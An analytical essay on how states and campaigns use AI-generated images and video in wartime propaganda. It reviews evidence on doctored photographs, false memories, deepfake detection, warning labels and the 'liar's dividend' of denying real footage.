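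The war brought more false claims of every kind. Between February and March, the number of articles on AI content rose by 127 and the number of all others by 310. Two more organisations took part in March, which accounts for a little of both increases.

The strongest evidence of replacement comes from June 2025. EDMO called the use of AI a new tactic in wartime disinformation, which had previously relied mostly on pictures taken out of context. It thought a shortage of real images might be partly responsible, because Israel had asked people not to share pictures of the places Iran had hit. AI can also produce scenes that no archive contains. People can find old footage of an airport on fire, but film of Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion airport in ruins had to be generated.

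### Was demand the limit?

The best-known argument that AI would change little came before most of this growth. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that making more false content doesn't lead people to consume more of it, because consumption is limited by demand. The internet already held far more false content than anyone could look at, but most people saw little of it, and a small group who went looking for it saw most.

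They also doubted that better quality would matter much. Anyone who wanted a convincing fake could already make one in Photoshop, and most people who spread false pictures didn't bother because a false caption was enough. They didn't expect much from tailoring content to individual viewers either, because there was little good evidence that this persuades people.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports much of this. Cesarini observes in *Flooding reality* that disinformation moves to whatever is drawing the most public attention. The Iran war accounted for 39% of EDMO's fact-checks in March and 11% in April, after the media had partly moved on. State campaigns seem to work the same way. *The Epstein files, the Iran war, or the Greenland crisis* (Maldita.es, 2026) reports that eleven fact-checking organisations, which monitored manipulation from Russia in ten countries between January and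 March, found existing narratives reframed around the news. The low engagement with much of the AI material in the EU diplomatic service's records also fits.

But a war can create a temporary shortage of relevant pictures. On the first day of an air campaign, millions of people want to see what has been hit, while governments shut down the internet, restrict photographers or ask the public not to share pictures. The shortage lasts for some hours or days, and a generative model can fill the gap with a picture of the right city and target. The makers of the fake Evin Prison video did this while the bombing was still under way.

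Simon, Altay and Mercier were mainly concerned with how much misinformation people consume in total. That total could stay the same while synthetic pictures make up a larger share of it. Their argument is therefore better evidence against a large rise in the number of people who believe misinformation than against synthetic pictures replacing older methods.

Fabricated pictures are being tailored to individual countries, which their argument didn't rule out. After the US Justice Department released new documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on 30 January 2026, fabricated pictures showed him with German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Slovak politician Ivan Korčok and Irish head of government Micheál Martin. EDMO describes these as local versions of a wider wave that relied on AI. It doesn't attribute them to a state, but a state could also repeat one accusation with a different politician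 for each country. This is much easier than tailoring a picture to each voter, and it needs no personal data.

### Could people have made the same fakes without AI?

Kapoor and Narayanan examined the question in terms of cost, reviewing 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *WIRED* had catalogued. Of these, 39 were not meant to deceive, including AI newsreaders that Venezuelan journalists used so that the government couldn't punish a human presenter.

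They concluded that a picture editor, video editor or voice impersonator could have produced content comparable to the deceptive cases for a modest sum. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, in which cheap fakes made without AI were about seven times as common as AI content.

Hungary's 2026 election resembled the cases in their review. EDMO reports deepfakes of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and an AI-generated picture of a huge crowd supporting the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. An editor could have enlarged a real crowd without AI by cloning, as North Korea did with its hovercraft. The campaign also included false-flag stunts at opposition demonstrations, an old form of staging. After the authorities seized a shipment of Ukrainian cash and gold, the government used words to make false claims about money laundering, while AI images on social media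 exaggerated the size of the haul. EDMO doesn't say who made the images. Magyar won the election in April, so the fakes weren't enough to keep Orbán in power, though they may have had some effect.

Several official fakes from 2026 also fit the cost argument. A competent Photoshop user could have taken the *Tehran Times*'s Google Earth picture of an intact base and added damage in an afternoon. Adding tears to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face would have taken more skill, but the White House can afford a good retoucher.

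The argument is weaker for video. With generative AI, Russian units could fake flag-raisings in villages that their soldiers couldn't reach alive. In 2020, no editor could have produced such footage fast enough to keep up with a general's claims, whatever they were paid. Without it, each of Explosive Media's Lego-style films would have taken an animation studio weeks to make, but a small group released them while the events they mocked were still in the news. Most of what Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed predates video tools this good.

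The volume of video has grown too. According to AI Uniti's *State of Narrative Attack* (2026), a company report that cites Microsoft's threat analysts, a single operation made more than 1,000 synthetic videos in one quarter, or about 11 a day. If each took an eight-hour day to make by hand, the operation would have needed some 15 full-time editors. Large states such as Russia or China could easily pay that many, so for them the saving is a convenience. A small contractor or a volunteer group probably couldn't, and so couldn't make the videos without AI.

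Kapoor and Narayanan's cases also came from elections, in which campaigners have reputations to protect. An army spreading false claims about its enemy has less to fear, so the share of harmless uses in an election is weak evidence of the share in a war.

### New tools, the same logic

Recorded Future, an American company that analyses cyber threats and influence operations, judged in July 2026 that AI had enhanced Iran's tactics without changing their logic. Two examples support this judgment. The Revolutionary Guards' media arm cloned a missile in a photograph in 2008, and state television showed an AI-generated jet wreck in 2025. Both fakes exaggerated Iran's strength.

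But a new tool can matter a great deal to a state without changing the "logic" of its propaganda. Radio and television didn't alter the basic aims of propaganda either, though they changed who could reach whom.

The most visible difference is what official accounts can publish at short notice. Governments have long issued doctored photographs, but they usually needed an existing photograph to alter. In 2017 Russia's Defence Ministry had to use images from a mobile game and old Iraqi footage, whereas the *Tehran Times* and an Iranian embassy had AI pictures ready on the first day of the 2026 war. These accounts could illustrate almost any claim without first finding a picture that seemed to show it.

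Organised campaigns have also adopted AI tools. EDMO observed in December 2025 that Russian war propaganda and similar campaigns were relying more on AI because it let them produce convincing fakes quickly and cheaply. The tools also make it easier to work in several formats, as Operation Overload did, or several languages, as CopyCop did. Earlier propagandists also translated their work, but they had to pay someone for each language and format.

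Explosive Media comes closest to changing how propaganda works, because it found a large audience with openly fictional videos after covert Iranian accounts had spent years trying to deceive people. Charles Ridley also used open fiction in 1942, when he edited film of Nazis to make them appear to dance. But he could only rearrange existing film, whereas a generative model can produce new scenes of a toy-like Trump to match each day's news.

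The effect of generative tools therefore varies greatly by method. In the table, "replaced" means that propagandists now use AI instead of the older method, and "cheapened" means that they do the same thing with less skill or time.

| Method | Effect of generative tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Replaced in part | Russian units add an AI soldier where they can't send a patrol, but still film real flag-raisings. Hungary's campaign used staged stunts alongside AI. |
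| Recaptioning | Mostly left alone | It was already almost free, and old material in a new context was still the most common type of claim in ImageWhisperer's data for March 2026. AI competes with it where no suitable footage exists. |
| Retouching | Cheapened, with manual work largely replaced | A typed request can now change a whole facial expression, which once took an expert. The editor still needs a real photograph, and the original can still expose the change. |
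| Composites | Cheapened, and replaced where a model can generate the whole picture | A fake meeting between two politicians no longer requires two photographs with matching light and angles. |
| Whole scenes | Greatly cheapened | Invented battles once required actors, a visual effects studio or a video game. Game footage still circulates, but AI scenes of ruined cities have drawn far larger audiences than most covert campaigns. |
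| Deepfakes | Cheapened | These depended on AI from the start, and ordinary consumer tools now do the work with less skill than in 2022. |

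## What manipulated pictures do to belief, and how states deny real ones

Easily made pictures matter little if nobody believes them, and view counts don't measure belief. Psychologists began testing how doctored photographs affect memory years before generative models could make them. More recent experiments cover deepfakes, labels, repetition and false claims that a real recording is fake.

### Doctored photographs and memory

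In *Changing History* (2007), Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus altered photographs of two protests. They added crowds to both sides of the famous picture of a man facing a line of tanks near Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989. They added police and aggressive-looking demonstrators to a picture of a peaceful antiwar march in Rome in 2003. The 299 participants were 187 Italian students and 112 older adults (total from UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos*, 2007). Each saw an original or doctored version of each picture, then answered questions about the events from memory.

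People who saw the added crowds in Beijing gave higher estimates of how many had taken part. The Rome picture had a wider effect. Of the students who saw the original, 34% said that people had been injured, compared with 67% of those who saw the doctored version, according to *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, a summary for psychology students. In the older group, those who saw the doctored picture also said they would be less likely to join a similar protest. That effect would be useful to a government that wanted to discourage protest, though the researchers asked only about intentions and did not check whether people later attended one.

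Some participants may have had no clear memory of the march for the picture to change. A student who barely remembered it but had just seen a photograph of police and angry men could reasonably guess that somebody got hurt. The experiment can't separate an altered memory from a sensible guess based on false evidence, though the difference hardly matters to a propagandist.

A much larger test took place in 2010, when the online magazine *Slate* invited readers to look back at some "notable political moments". Frenda, Knowles and colleagues analysed the answers of 5,269 people in *False memories of fabricated political events* (2013). Each person saw a photograph with a short caption for each of three real events and one of five invented ones, and said whether they remembered each event.

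| Invented event | Photograph | Said they remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton airs an advertisement linking Barack Obama to a controversial pastor | Altered | 68% |
| Dick Cheney rebukes John Edwards in a debate for mentioning Cheney's daughter | Real, with a false caption | 65% |
| Obama shakes hands with Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad | Altered | 47% |
| Senator Joseph Lieberman votes to find President Clinton guilty | Altered | 40% |
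| George W. Bush entertains a baseball player at his ranch while New Orleans is under water | Altered | 31% |

Half of the readers said they remembered the invented event, and 27% said they had seen it on the news. One wrote that the Clinton advertisement, which never aired, had "solidified my disgust" with her. The magazine then told readers that one of the four events was false and asked them to pick it out. About a quarter of the whole sample had said they remembered the invented event and then picked a different event as the false one.

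The unaltered Cheney picture worked almost as well as the most effective altered one. The older-methods hypothesis would predict this, but the comparison isn't fair because Cheney and Edwards really had discussed Cheney's daughter in that debate, so the caption only distorted something readers half remembered. The study also had no group that read the captions without pictures, so it doesn't show how much the photographs contributed. Readers who remembered more of the real events were more likely to "remember" the false one. Frenda and colleagues suggest that political awareness may make people more susceptible, but some readers may just tend to answer yes.

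### How a picture becomes a memory

A memory doesn't include a reliable record of where it came from. According to the source monitoring framework, which Frenda and colleagues use, people infer the source from the qualities of the memory, quickly and often without noticing. If a scene comes to mind with a face, a place and some colour, and feels familiar, they tend to conclude that they witnessed it or saw it on the news. A photograph supplies those details. Someone who saw a doctored picture of Obama shaking Ahmadinejad's hand a minute ago can picture the handshake easily, and may take that ease as a sign that they saw it in 2009.

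The scene also has to fit what the viewer already thinks. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to remember Bush's holiday during the flood, and conservatives were more likely to remember Obama's handshake. The other three events showed no political difference. To explain this, Frenda and colleagues asked 205 other people to rate how much they liked each political side and how much they approved of each act, on scales from 1 to 7. They then scored the fit between the two ratings:

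fit = 6 − |liking for the politician's side − approval of the act|

Someone who rates both Republicans and the holiday 2 gets a fit of 6, because a disliked politician is doing a disliked thing, while someone who rates Republicans 6 and the holiday 2 gets a fit of 2. People found events with a higher fit more realistic and easier to imagine. Liberals and conservatives differed in fit only on the holiday and the handshake, the same two events that had divided *Slate*'s readers. The explanation is plausible, but only 285 of those readers called themselves conservative, or fewer than 60 for each invented event, so the size of the political differences is very uncertain.

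### Telling synthetic video from real

People are only slightly better than chance at recognising AI video. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 study in which 973 American adults watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were real, and the rest were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified about 11 of the 18 correctly (62.5%), while guessing would have averaged nine.

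On average, participants predicted their own scores almost exactly, but they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high against other people. Those who were overconfident about individual clips were also more willing to share them and more inclined to call them real. This doesn't establish that certainty causes sharing, since some people may be both more confident and more prone to share.

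These participants knew that some of the clips were fake, and their only task was to look for signs of fakery. Someone scrolling through war footage has neither advantage, and video models have improved since the test.

People mistake real videos for synthetic ones as well as the reverse. Suppose a person with this accuracy watches 1,000 videos, 100 of them synthetic, and judges both kinds equally well. They would correctly suspect about 63 synthetic videos and wrongly suspect about 338 real ones, so 84% of the videos they suspected would be real. A viewer who expects few fakes would presumably suspect fewer real videos but miss more synthetic ones.

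### Is a deepfake more persuasive than a sentence?

Researchers have not clearly shown that deepfakes mislead people more than older formats do. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, found only six studies comparing deepfakes with text or with text and photographs. Two found no significant difference in the false memories the formats produced, two found that deepfakes were no more credible than text, and two found that they were more credible and vivid.

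*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes a test of homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals. The 443 participants got the story as video, synthetic audio or text. The videos planted false memories and in some cases cut stated willingness to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. The study is a fair test of what an amateur can do, but a state could afford better fakes.

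Text can be very persuasive without a picture. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested 8,221 Americans on claims from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, including one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Of those who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a version by GPT-3, a model that is now very old. As in the DCWeekly survey, using AI made little difference to how persuasive the articles were. The effects were large partly because few people had firm views on such obscure claims, and because the researchers asked for their opinions straight after they had read the articles.

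If text works this well, a deepfake helps a campaign mainly when text would not be noticed or shared. These experiments don't measure that advantage, because the researchers put each version in front of participants.

### What a label can undo

The EU's duty to label deepfakes will fully protect viewers only if people can disregard a picture they know is artificial. In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash tested this with three experiments on nearly 600 British adults. For the first, an artist added protesters and riot police to a photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay. One group saw the picture with a prominent note that it had been "Photoshopped". For the other two, the artist made a good fake of the 2011 royal wedding and a deliberately terrible one, which included a police motorcycle without a front wheel.

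Both the convincing fakes and the obvious or labelled ones led people to believe that more of the spectators had been protesters. The effect was medium-sized, and undermining the picture's credibility didn't reliably reduce it. Most people had seen the note, since 27 of 32 volunteers in a separate check could repeat its gist. Nash suggests that the sight of protesters and police made the idea of unrest feel familiar, or called up images of real protests elsewhere, and that people mistook these for memories of the event. But the effects were narrower than in the Rome experiment. Only eight of 28 comparisons showed significant differences, mostly on points close to what the pictures depicted.

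Deepfake videos can also influence viewers who have been warned, or suspect, that they are fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which a total of 673 people watched a video of someone who appeared to confess to a crime or a moral offence. Many still relied on the confession to judge guilt after being warned that the video was fake. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes another study in which deepfakes lowered support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake, and fact-checks repaired only part of the damage.

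Warnings are still worth giving. In an experiment with about 1,000 people, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a warning made viewers much more likely to think that a video of a witness was fake. It also made them rate the video as less reliable, but this effect was only about half as large. Some viewers apparently accept that a video is fake but still treat it as information.

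### Repetition and apparent agreement

A campaign can also work by sending many messages, even if each one is weak. People judge whether a statement is true partly by how easily they take it in, and repetition makes it easier. Psychologists call the resulting increase in belief the illusory truth effect. Repetition can also make a claim seem more widely believed, and people often follow what they think others believe.

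When a campaign posts identical text hundreds of times, readers notice the copying and may resent it. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether a language model could hide the repetition. They had ChatGPT reword copied posts from two real American campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about the pandemic. The reworded posts had a 44% more varied vocabulary and kept nearly all of the meaning. The 1,200 participants saw ten posts on each subject. In the two test groups, seven of the ten repeated the campaign's message, either word for word or paraphrased.

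Neither the paraphrased nor the copied posts changed belief significantly overall. The paraphrased posts raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 on a six-point scale, which could be chance, although Republicans moved more than Democrats. People who read the paraphrases did think more of the public accepted the campaign's story, by 1.7 points compared with the control group (plausible range 0.2 to 3.2). The copied posts raised perceived acceptance by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap between 1.7 and 1.2 could easily be chance too, so the experiment doesn't establish that paraphrasing raises perceived acceptance more than copying does. The clearest drawback of copying was that it made people less willing to share the posts, an effect paraphrasing did not have.

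Dash and colleagues tested only text. A generative model could do the same with pictures by making clips of one invented explosion as seen from five windows, as if five neighbours had filmed it. Viewers who would doubt a single clip might believe five that seem to confirm each other. An old photograph can't provide this kind of support, because every copy is recognisably the same picture.

### From the laboratory to a campaign

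Experimenters make sure that people look at the material, and they usually measure the effect within minutes. A real campaign has to reach people, compete for their attention and have an effect that lasts until they vote, fight or protest. GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 points among people who read them. If one adult in 200 reads such an article on a state's website, average agreement in the country rises by about 0.1 points (19 ÷ 200), and by less once some readers forget it or hear the other side.

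One recent experiment measured a similar gap using conversation instead of pictures. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single open conversation on the subject, in an ordinary survey experiment, moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, which the researchers call a large effect. The researchers had tried to deliver as much persuasion as possible during the eight weeks, but people mostly use chatbots for other things.

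None of the picture experiments followed a real state campaign in this way. The small effects measured in the field come from studies of advertising and chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about a fake air strike during a blackout. A short-lived belief can also be enough, since the accounts that told Tehran's residents to march on Evin Prison needed them to believe it only for an afternoon.

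### The liar's dividend

Fakes also make real recordings easier to deny. Once people know that video can be fabricated, someone embarrassed by a genuine video can claim it is fake. In 2019, Chesney and Citron called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend".

When Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) wrote *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, they knew of only one earlier series of experiments on the liar's dividend, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025). That series had five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in total. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a false reply, which either claimed that nobody can tell what is true any more or accused the politician's opponents of a smear.

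The lie reduced opposition to the politician when people had read about the scandal. In the first experiment, about 44% opposed the politician when there was no reply, compared with 32% to 34% after a false claim of misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable. The lie mostly failed when people had watched the scandal on video. Only one of four tests showed a gain in support, from blaming opponents, in an experiment run just after the 2022 elections. Belief in the scandal did not fall consistently, so some people may have wanted a reason to keep supporting the politician more than an explanation.

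Grohmann and colleagues suspected that people had since come to trust video less. Early in 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and claimed that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

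The result is weaker than it looks because an apology admits the offence. The gap between denying and apologising may therefore reflect the harm of confessing as much as the benefit of lying. The study had no comparison group in which the politician stayed silent. The participants had also never heard of these politicians, so they had little but the statement to judge them by. Only about a sixth of the gain from denial came from people believing the video was a deepfake. The rest may have come from the denial sounding more confident than the apology.

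Outside the laboratory, people don't always believe a politician who calls a real recording fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol falsely said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X and found that 91.4% distrusted the statement and 1.9% trusted it. Many commenters pointed to overlapping voices and inside jokes that they thought no model could yet produce. Others just said that his character was well known.

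Mohamed also examined replies to a fake recording in which Sudan's military ruler, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. An Israeli news presenter posted it in March 2024. Distrust appeared in 82.1% of the replies, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. People more often attacked the presenter's motives, and some accepted the recording and defended the orders. Popular replies are a poor sample of opinion in a country at war, and taking sides helps a reply become popular. Still, these users seem to have judged both recordings mainly by whom they already trusted, which happened to give the right answer both times.

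### When governments call real footage fake

A government can benefit from the liar's dividend without owning a generative model, because other people's fakes make its denial plausible. It doesn't have to name a particular fake either. After police used force against voters in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, answered a question about the images by saying he had seen fake photographs dating from 2012. His answer gave sympathetic viewers a reason to withhold judgment, though it did not address the pictures he was asked about.

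ASL19 reports that in 2026 the Iranian state both spread AI-generated scenes and dismissed authentic broadcasts as AI when they contradicted its account of the war. Its example of a dismissal is a genuine press conference by Benjamin Netanyahu, which social media accounts called a deepfake while rumours of his death were circulating. ASL19 attributes the claim to those accounts, not to a named ministry or broadcaster, so the example is better evidence of a habit among government supporters than of an official denial.

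In an official denial, the Russian Defence Ministry called a video of a Ukrainian flag in Kostyantynivka AI-generated. Viewers who had learned to distrust Russia's altered flag videos had some reason to distrust Ukraine's flag videos too, so Russia could benefit from the suspicion its own fakes had caused.

Ordinary users can also dismiss real pictures as fake, which may help a government or hurt it. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran, Factnameh expected the usual flood of old pictures with new captions. It did not come, because so many residents had filmed the strikes that there was no shortage of real pictures. Instead, people called real pictures fake. Some users insisted that a photograph of a body in the rubble came from Syria, but it was from Tehran. Many also dismissed a video of a missile throwing cars into the air on a busy street as AI-made propaganda for the regime.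 Factnameh considers the video authentic. It appears to be the clip of the Borhan Street strike, and other specialists have not reached a firm conclusion about that clip.

These users were mostly hostile to the Iranian government, and its record of staging evidence gave them grounds for suspicion. Their denials hid civilian deaths that the government might have wanted the world to see. A state known for fabrication can therefore fail to convince people with real pictures, while the enemy that carried out the bombing benefits from denials made by others.

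### Pictures that don't need belief

Official accounts in Sudan kept using synthetic media even when people knew its origin. A member of the public made a fake recording of the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. National television shared it after it had been declared AI-generated, Mohamed reports. The Sovereign Council, the country's ruling body, also circulated an AI-generated video of the Jebel Marra region. Mohamed worries that people will stop caring whether such material is true, as long as it suits their side.

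A state can still use a picture that nobody believes to test loyalty. Repeating an accurate announcement reveals little, because anyone can do it. An official who praises the capture of a town that Ukrainian troops still hold shows obedience and becomes partly responsible for the lie. Supporters who cheerfully share an obvious fake of their leader as a king or a pope are also showing friends which side they are on, and they may enjoy annoying the other side.

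Intimidation doesn't depend on deception either. David King wondered whether crude Soviet retouching was meant as a warning, and the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong could work as one. The White House added tears to a picture of her real arrest. Another activist who knew the tears were fake could still conclude that the government would arrest protesters and humiliate them in front of millions. Nobody has shown that officials intended to intimidate activists, and no experiment described here measured fear.

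Ridicule makes people associate someone with a quality such as weakness or cowardice, and an invented scene can do that as well as a real one. Viewers of Charles Ridley's film of dancing Nazis learned nothing new about the German army, but they may have found marching columns less impressive afterwards. Nash's results suggest one way this could happen, since even an unconvincing fake led people to think there had been more protesters. However, that fake was a photograph of a real event, and a cartoon of a politician may not have the same effect.

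Entertaining propaganda reaches people who would switch off an official broadcast. Explosive Media's films showed Donald Trump as a plastic figure, and viewers knew they weren't watching real footage. They watched because the films were funny and topical, and they took in Iran's version of the war along with the jokes.

Corrections do little to counter this. A fact-checker can establish that Levy Armstrong did not cry, but people who shared the picture to laugh at her may have known that already.
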